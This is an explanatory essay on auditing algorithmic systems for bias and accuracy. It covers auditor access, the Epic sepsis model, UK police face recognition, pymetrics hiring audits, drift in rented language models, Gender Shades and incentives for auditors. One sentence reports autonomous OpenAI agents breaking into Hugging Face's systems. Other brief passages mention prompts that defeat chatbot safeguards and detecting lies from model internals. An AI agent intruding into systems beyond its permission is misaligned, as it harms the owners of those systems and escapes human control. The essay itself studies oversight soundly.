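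The best source of demographic data is usually people's own answers, stored where decision-makers cannot see them. Even a modest sample of answers lets an auditor check how often inferred demographics are wrong. Without such a sample, the auditor should report a range, because names and addresses alone are generally consistent with many different disparities. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that an audit's results can vary even with complete data, so auditors should measure that variation before attributing a change to missing labels.

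### What each level of access makes possible

| Access | What the auditor could see at the call centre | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "Interview" or "reject" for each application | Paired tests and selection rates |
| Scores | The estimated probability of leaving | Detecting changes too small to alter a decision, trying other cut-offs |
| Internals | The weights and intermediate calculations | Searching systematically for failures, tracing their causes |
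| Training data | The files of past recruits | Counting groups, checking labels |
| Documents | Design decisions and earlier test results | Finding shortcuts and gaps in the company's own tests |
| Staff | The developers' explanations | Understanding undocumented choices, getting the tests to run |

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs has black-box access, and one with full access to its internals has white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the last three rows "outside-the-box" access. A company can grant these kinds of access separately, so an auditor may have the training data but not the weights.

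*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk for the company than deeper access.

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs access to more than a system's outputs. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors who see only outputs mostly find the problems they thought to look for. A system may pass simple tests for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning that affects other cases. Auditors also learn little from outputs about what causes a problem, and a language model's explanation of a decision often does not match how it reached it.

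One of their examples is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can show only that it did not do so in the conversations the auditor tried. If the auditor also cannot work out the user's politics from the model's internal activity, they have much better reason to think that politics does not affect the answers. An auditor could check a hiring model for race or sex in the same way. If they found a trace of race, they could neutralise it and see whether the decisions change, as Karvonen and Marks did.

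Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite concerns rare failures, such as unusual prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, rather than average differences between groups. An auditor looking for bias may need documents and data more than the model's weights. The main flaw in the hospital software was the outcome it was designed to predict, which an auditor could have learned from a document without seeing the model.

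Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. A competitor who obtained the weights could copy years of work, and nobody can undo a leak. Training files may contain medical or employment records of people who never agreed to show them to an auditor. Even black-box access carries some risk, because people have used ordinary queries to copy models and extract training data, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

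While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. That is plausible for source code alone, since the code that trains a model shows little about what the model has learned. But it doesn't justify withholding weights, training data or the company's own test results from auditors.

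### Measuring the value of access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much each resource helps an auditor. They used a small neural network as the auditor and varied what it could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented computing power.

In the fairness task, the auditing network had to estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 invented records with five inputs, including group membership. They rewarded large gaps in some classifiers and penalised them in others to produce a wide range of gaps. They then trained the auditing network on 1,155 of the classifiers, labelled with their gaps, and tested it on 253 others.

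| Resource | How the researchers varied it |
|---|---|
| Access | The yes-or-no prediction, then the score, then one to three layers of intermediate calculations |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate, half from each group |
| Computing power | 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers in the auditing network |

Except in the smallest networks, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. It makes sense that access helped so little, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, and an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

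Another task was to recognise when a reported answer had not come from the submitted input. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and measured how often the auditing network rated a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. With only yes-or-no predictions, the network's rate stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Access to the classifier's score added 0.08 on average, the last layer of calculations 0.06, and the first layer, closest to the input, 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Internal access therefore helped most, but even full access raised the average only to about 0.69.

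The researchers also tried to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Giving the auditing network access to one layer of a model's internal calculations raised the average score by 0.13, and further layers added little. With the most data and full access, the score was 0.99 for the kind of lie the network had trained on but 0.67 for other kinds, and deeper access lowered the score for some of those.

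The fairness result comes from tiny models with invented data and two groups, so its exact numbers do not apply to a commercial hiring system. The auditing network was trained on more than a thousand similar models with known gaps between the groups, which no real auditor could do. A real auditor can subtract one group's selection rate from the other's. This takes almost no computing power but needs more than 100 queries, because with 50 people per group and rates near 50%, the estimate would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. The experiment also did not cover error rates or access to training data, documents and staff.

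Its broader lesson, that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, is still convincing. If a company refuses to share its model's weights but provides 20,000 decisions with reliable group data, an auditor may still be able to assess selection rates well. That would not be enough to find out why the rates differ or whether the answers are genuine.

### Safeguards for evidence and secrets

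An audited company may, deliberately or not, supply evidence that does not represent how its system treats people. The auditor should therefore choose both the period and the sample, preferably drawing the sample at random from a complete list of decisions in that period. Logs make this possible if they record each application, score, cut-off, final decision and model version. The auditor can then resubmit some logged applications and check whether the results match the logs, though some of a language model's results will differ by chance.

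Auditors can also choose each query based on earlier answers, which helps them find where disparities are largest. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method of this kind, designed to learn how a system treats different groups without learning enough to copy the system. The paper also extends the method to cases where the system's owner alters some answers, provided that each answer is more likely to be genuine than altered.

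A company can let auditors examine a model's internals without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run analyses on the company's computers but not download the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Some requests might reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so the company and the auditors would need a way to settle disputes about such requests.

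Alternatively, auditors can work in a secure room at the company. International inspectors already visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that similar contracts and rules could make leaks by auditors about as unlikely as leaks by employees, who also know a company's secrets and sometimes leave for competitors.

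Auditors can work on site and still have limited access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Auditors should publish the terms of their access so that readers can tell which problems the audit could have found.

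Outsiders who test a system without permission also need legal protection. Companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop them from gathering data, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Public records laws helped the reporters who investigated COMPAS and Rotterdam's fraud model, but such laws generally do not cover a private employer's files. Deborah Raji proposed that US regulators obtain data from companies and share it with outside auditors certified by an oversight board, which would also set standards. This would give outsiders evidence they cannot collect themselves, but journalists and small campaign groups would benefit only if they were certified or worked with a certified auditor.

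## What can an audit establish about accuracy, fairness and transparency?

Even with plenty of data and full access, an auditor can establish only what the audit was designed to test. The result becomes misleading when someone uses it to support a broader claim, as when a vendor offers a check of its code as evidence that its clients hire fairly.

### Accuracy in another hospital

Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from training, but those cases come from the same places and years as the training data. External validation means testing the model on new people, preferably somewhere else. An outsider can do this without reading any code if they have the model's scores and a reliable record of what happened to those people afterwards.

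Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, offered them a model that warned doctors which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it while outsiders knew little about how well it worked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. So 88% of the stays with alerts did not involve sepsis, and the model missed 67% of the stays that did.

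Epic had reported much better figures, which implied that a patient with sepsis would score higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan this happened 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it. That is a fair reason not to assume that every hospital would have got Michigan's results, but it also means that hospitals could not use Epic's figures to predict their own.

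In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. In 2024 another Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues, found that the original version appeared accurate when the researchers counted scores from a patient's whole stay, including the hours after doctors had begun to respond. When they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, the model did about as well as guessing. It seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so its predictions would be of little use to them.

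An accuracy figure can therefore be correct and still prove very little, because a validation that uses the developer's target will repeat any mistake the developer made in choosing it. Such a validation would have found almost nothing wrong with the hospital software that predicted spending instead of need.

### A face search with known answers

Face recognition has an unusually clear target, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, British police run about 25,000 searches a month that compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office commissioned a test of the software from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, which reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies*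 (2025).

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, so the software could find the right person. In another 3,914 searches it did not, so any match was false. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and officers see only the matches whose scores reach a threshold.

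| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

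At a threshold of 0.80, almost 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else, compared with 3.0% for Asian women and 5.3% for Asian men. The false match rate was also much higher for people under 42 than for older people. An audit by ethnicity alone would have reported a rate of 5.5% for Black people without showing that nearly all of those errors involved women.

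Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches but created a different gap between racial groups. The software then found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

False matches mainly threaten people in the database, who may come under suspicion for something a stranger did. The laboratory estimated who they would be if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, 9% of the false top matches. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top matches. (The database in this calculation still contained equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one.)

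These figures are good evidence of a large difference, but they don't establish its exact size. The 9.9% comes from searches for 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The figure for white women appears to reflect a single false match. The press reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, but one more false match for a white woman would have reduced the ratio to about 50. Most of the volunteers' photographs were also clear and well posed, while security camera images often aren't. The laboratory did not test whether officers catch the software's errors, although police rules require two people to check a match and look for other evidence.

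We also need the threshold to know which row of the table describes real searches. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office did say that the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below.

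Documents seen by the two journalists show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches must have been correct, since a poor photograph lowers the score of a true match too. But nobody has published how many were correct, and without that number the police cannot show that the benefits of the lower threshold outweighed its harms.

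The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says the police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. Error rates could still differ between groups at those settings. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the current software produced false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for Black men or white people, and the laboratory judged these differences too small to be statistically significant.

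### One hiring vendor, three examinations

Three teams have audited the hiring software of the company pymetrics in different ways, so it is possible to compare what they could find. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, a model learns to distinguish at least 50 current employees from other players, then recommends applicants who play like those employees. Employers usually reject applicants the model does not recommend. Even a perfectly accurate model would only find people who resemble current employees.

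The company's own researchers studied 60 models that had assessed about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men, both well above the four-fifths threshold. But the ratios for Black candidates had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8.

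In 2020 pymetrics paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check whether its software worked as the company claimed. It paid through a grant, which the university received in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they read the code for seven completed models and had the data for one of them. The code did not use race or sex in training, and it correctly applied the four-fifths rule before release. The auditors tried to get a biased model past this check by manipulating the data on current employees, but failed. A data scientist could still have uploaded an untested model by hand, though a colleague first had to review the work and a checklist of more than 100 questions.

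Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but noted that they had not examined whether the games predict job performance, how released models treated real applicants, or how the models affected combined groups such as Black women. The check before release also relied on people who had already played the games, who may differ from the applicants for a particular job.

The third examination, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, so the vendor as a whole again passed the four-fifths test.

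The researchers then looked at each position separately, in line with US guidelines. They had enough data on Black applicants for 772 positions, and found adverse impact against them in 82. Black applicants had submitted 39,986 applications for those 82 positions, or 25.87% of all their applications.

An invented vendor with two clients shows how both results can be true:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for group B |
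|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Support job | 165 of 300 | 165 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 225 of 400 (56%) | 205 of 400 (51%) | 0.91 |

The vendor passes overall, although a quarter of group B's applications went to a job where the model put the group at a serious disadvantage. Equal treatment in the support job does not help the people who applied to be analysts. Combining the data is reasonable to measure how the vendor's models behave on average, or if each job has too few applicants to test. Combined data cannot show that a particular employer's model is fair, but the official example for New York City's audit law appears to combine data from different employers in this way.

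Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. At first, 136 positions (17.6%) met both conditions. The researchers then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests and aims to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of flagged positions. This left the 82 positions (10.6%), of which about four might be false alarms. However, a regulator investigating one employer has run only one test and could reasonably consider the uncorrected result. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since the uncorrected test found adverse impact against white applicants in only 1.9% of positions.

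The missing data are a bigger worry. The company had told the earlier auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but in these records race was missing for 60% of applicants. Some employers had not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues believe they underestimated the problem, because they could not test positions with too few applicants of known race. More complete data would probably reveal more affected positions, but the 25.87% figure could rise or fall, since people who withhold their race may seek different jobs or play the games differently.

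The records also covered groups defined by both race and sex, which the company-funded audit had left out. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions where Black women faced adverse impact relative to the group with the highest selection rate.

These findings don't prove unlawful discrimination, because the researchers did not know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, or how employers used the recommendations. The findings also don't contradict the company-funded audit, because a company can properly check every model before release and still have some that disadvantage the people who later apply.

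### Rejected by every employer

Because pymetrics served many employers, its records could also reveal a harm that no employer could detect alone. The company reuses game results for 330 days, so one bad performance may count against an applicant repeatedly. In 42 cases, different companies even used the same model.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if rejections were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions, and only about 1 in 6,000 from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

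They also had 495 models score a sample of 939 applicants. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that attracted similar applicants, it took 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment, in which experimenters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, most of which presumably did not share a vendor. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance predicts. The comparison is only suggestive, because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally attractive to employers, whereas real applicants differ. If some people are less suited to most of the jobs they seek, separate human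 recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. Researchers would need an independent measure of how good the applicants were to find out how much of the pattern comes from relying on one vendor.

An audit of selection rates can miss cases where the same people are rejected repeatedly, because those people need not be concentrated in any protected group. Repeated rejection still matters to someone who sends ten applications and is, in effect, evaluated only once.

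### How long a result lasts

An audit describes a system at a particular time. This matters less when an organisation runs its own model and decides when to change it. Many organisations now rent a language model from a provider, which can change or withdraw the model while the organisations keep using the old audit.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all. Facchini gave models from five providers a start-up pitch and asked them whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university varied to signal sex, origin and an elite or ordinary education. Each run made 25 requests for each of 216 founder profiles.

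Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service the audit had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and it showed a different pattern of preferences when given identical prompts. It gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Repeating the second test five weeks later showed no detectable change.

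The evidence supports a change in the overall pattern of preferences. Taken together, differences this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times, but no single preference changed enough to pass the strictest test. The 2025 records also lack the label that would confirm which model answered, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company changed the model itself or only the way it ran.

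The study's main effect, a premium for founders from elite universities, does not concern a protected trait and might even be justified if those founders succeed more often. It was also durable, appearing in all 16 runs of the original pitch. GPT-4.1's small preference for female founders, which is closer to what discrimination law covers, showed no reliable change. The study therefore shows that the size and form of a bias can change while its direction stays the same, but not that every finding of bias goes out of date within a year.

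DeepSeek's newer model is the clearest example. The older model invested in elite founders 7 percentage points more often than in others, and the newer one 33 points more often. But among the founders who received funding, the extra amount given to elite founders fell from about €30,000 to about €9,000. An auditor who re-tested only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

Providers give little warning of such changes. They promise between zero and six months' notice, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months for a model when their policies promised six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one model to its successor under the old name. New York City lets employers rely on an audit for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, and requiring providers to identify the exact model version in every answer. Otherwise an employer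 may not know that the model has changed since its audit.

### What documents and explanations leave out

A company can be transparent about how it built a system, how the system reaches decisions, or what happens to the people those decisions affect, but companies rarely provide all three kinds of information.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release. Auditors need information about training data to look for inherited bias, and information about how the models are used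 to look for harm to real people.

A high score means that a company has published a lot, but the information could still be wrong or the model unfair. A developer could even get full marks for disclosing a serious disparity. Still, disclosure gives outsiders something to check. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* recounts a survey of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, which found that the industry rarely revealed its methods or how it tried to avoid bias. Compared with those vendors, pymetrics was unusually open. Its documents described its fairness check accurately, but only the records of applications revealed which positions had a problem.

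Audit results can also be published late or without a crucial detail. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their face search more than a year before the public did. A deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that the office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The laboratory's report gives error rates for every group at five thresholds, but readers still don't know which one the police use.

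Explanations of individual decisions can miss disparities between groups and their causes. An applicant from the south who was rejected by the call centre's model based on home district might learn that a northern address would have got her an interview. She could then correct a wrong address or ask why her address should matter. But she would not learn that most of group B lives in the south, or that recruits from group B left because supervisors harassed them. Someone has to compare many applicants to find the disparity, and talk to the people who left to learn its cause.

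Language models can also write explanations in ordinary prose. These are easier to read but can leave out what changed the decision, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. An auditor can treat such an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the factors it mentions and some it omits.

### Which claims each audit supports

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues, after examining early public audits of hiring tools, that auditing will not produce accountability by itself. One practical reason is that "audited" can refer to any of the following kinds of work:

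| Kind of audit | What a good result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | The model predicted the recorded outcome well for these people, in this place | The outcome is the right target, or the model will work as well elsewhere |
| Laboratory test by group | Error rates were similar under the tested conditions and settings | Error rates are similar in use, with other thresholds, worse data and human review |
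| Average across a vendor's clients | The vendor's models have little adverse impact overall | A particular employer's model has none |
| Review of code and procedures | The company's checks work as it describes | Released models treat real applicants equally |
| Records for each position | No large disparity appeared among applicants whose group is known | The model chooses good employees, or treats applicants of unknown group equally |
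| Records across employers | Rejections are no more concentrated on the same people than chance predicts | Each employer's decisions are fair or accurate |
| Paired test of a rented model | The tested signal did not noticeably change this version's answers on that date | Later versions will behave the same way, or other clues have no effect |
| Transparency index | The developer has published certain information | The information is true, or the system is fair |
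| Explanation of one decision | Certain inputs moved this person's score | Those inputs are legitimate, or the person's group is treated equally |

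## Does it matter that the auditor is independent?

The usual argument for independent audits is that developers often have reasons not to look for bias or not to publish what they find, that the people affected cannot test the system themselves, and that outsiders ask questions that developers don't. If all this is true, some serious biases will stay hidden unless someone who does not answer to the developer looks for them. The argument also depends on outsiders having the skill and access to find anything.

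### Reasons not to look or not to publish

Companies also have reasons to look for bias, because lawsuits and bad publicity cost money and a model that fails for one group is a worse product. News outlets reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But as Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues point out in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), companies seldom publish the results of their own audits or reveal whether they acted on them.

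A vendor has more financial reason to look for bias in its software when someone else is likely to find it. Suppose a vendor's hiring software is biased, correcting it would cost $200,000, and the vendor would lose $1 million if the bias became public. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected cost of doing nothing is $50,000, so a vendor that cared only about money would leave the software alone. If outside audits raise the chance to 40%, the expected cost rises to $400,000, and correcting the software becomes cheaper. The possibility of an independent audit could therefore lead vendors to correct even systems that no outsider ever examines.

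Several organisations have kept quiet about problems they knew of. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became important to its products. (Google said one of them, Timnit Gebru, had resigned.) The paper also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias. Public bodies can keep quiet too. The British police chiefs learned about the bias in their face search more than a year before the public did.

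Such cases don't show how common suppression is, because a finding that a company successfully hides leaves no public trace. The premise is therefore better supported as a claim about whether companies publish their findings than about whether they look for problems. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now promotes independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that no one forces AI companies to work with outside experts, so they "kind of write their own rules".

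### What affected people can find out

A rejected applicant sees only their own decision. At the call centre, someone from group B who would have stayed gets the same rejection letter as someone who would have left, and neither can compare it with the letters sent to group A. The applicant may not know that software was involved, since organisations rarely disclose that they use it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend requiring organisations to tell people when they do.

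There are exceptions. Anyone can send a chatbot two versions of a question, and Twitter's users drew attention to its biased photo cropping. Complaints can also direct inspectors to real problems. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at their next inspection. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely than others to report street problems to the city. If the same is true of software, the people it harms most may complain least.

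The premise is therefore sound for hiring, lending and welfare, where each person sees only their own result. But it supports testing by anyone who can compare many cases, including a regulator. Independent researchers often cannot make such comparisons either. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

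### Gender Shades

The best-known case of outsiders asking a new question is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It found that existing test collections contained mostly light-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of a collection released by the US government, so software could fail for most of them and still get a high overall score.

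The researchers assembled a new collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin types. The researchers chose skin type over race because people of the same race can look very different and racial categories vary between countries.

In 2017 they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. It classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, depending on the company. But darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the collection, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. No company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%. Differences in photo quality between countries could not fully explain this, because the same pattern appeared among the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and poses.

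The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had been testing face recognition software for years, but according to Raji and colleagues, its regular tests did not measure demographic differences until after *Gender Shades*. In 2019, NIST found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

NIST did not answer to the vendors, so a conflict of interest cannot easily explain the omission. It had the access and expertise but had not asked the question. The people who did ask it were not complete outsiders either, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the study appeared. The episode supports having auditors with varied backgrounds and interests at least as much as it supports independence. For example, a company that sells software to the police naturally thinks first about what officers want,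 while residents of the areas those officers patrol may have different concerns.

### Did naming the companies make a difference?

The *Gender Shades* researchers borrowed a procedure from computer security, where people who discover a flaw warn the company before the public. They sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

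| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The results for Amazon and Kairos don't show what would have happened without the publicity, because nobody tested those two companies in 2017. Their software might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't pick the companies at random. They chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because it was selling its software to the police.

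The better evidence of an effect comes from the named companies. All three released new versions within about seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. Accuracy improved most for the group the study had highlighted, although error rates for lighter-skinned men were already too low to fall much further. Publication therefore probably prompted, or at least hastened, the corrections, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos cannot show by how much.

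The new versions' overall error rates were also 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower. The companies already had a commercial reason to find the problem, so ignorance may be a better explanation than a conflict of interest for their failure to correct it earlier.

The retest also shows why it matters who reports a result. IBM said its new software had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in a similar test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers in which the software's confidence was above 99%, whereas the outside researchers counted every answer. Both figures may have been correct, but a customer who planned to use every answer would have needed the second.

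These results measure the effect of public naming more than the effect of independence. An independent report that stayed confidential would not have embarrassed anyone, and IBM might have acted just as quickly if its own staff had published the same figures. The improvement was also limited to one task. Software that guesses a woman's sex more accurately may still confuse her face with someone else's, which is the error NIST found.

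### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Testing whether the auditor's independence matters in itself requires changing who chooses and pays the auditors while leaving the audited organisations otherwise alone. No one seems to have tried this with AI, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did it with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

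The law there required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure air and water pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some measurements and made up the results.

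All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment. About half of them kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
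- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower readings. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the effect did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

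About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

This is strong evidence that incentives can corrupt an audit and that changing them can fix it. It does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the measurements, and checks would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy improved the reports further.

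Gujarat's old system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors every two years, could ban those who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant more than three years in a row. These rules did little good while the plants controlled the auditors' income and hardly anyone checked the audits.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that independence matters. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners avoided emissions testing stations that failed cars, and in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who might later buy other services from them. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. But the evidence on making companies change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor has fewer ties to the company and also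 knows less about it.

### How far the pollution result carries over

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. AI audits differ from pollution audits in at least two important ways.

Bias audits are harder to check than pollution audits. A pollution reading has a legal limit and a second engineer can repeat the measurement, but the parties to a bias audit may disagree about which measure to use, which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable. An AI auditor who wants to please a client seldom needs to invent numbers, because it is easier to choose a question with a favorable answer, such as the average impact ratio across all of a vendor's clients. Assigning auditors at random would not prevent this if the vendor still chose the question. Somebody else would have to set the scope, and the people who repeat a sample of audits would have to check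 the auditors' choices as well as their arithmetic.

The other difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so plants had a reason to reduce pollution once the regulator knew about it. A truthful report of a biased hiring system might change nothing if the vendor faced no penalty and nobody published the result. With *Gender Shades*, publicity seems to have taken the place of a penalty, but publicity works best on well-known companies that care about their reputation.

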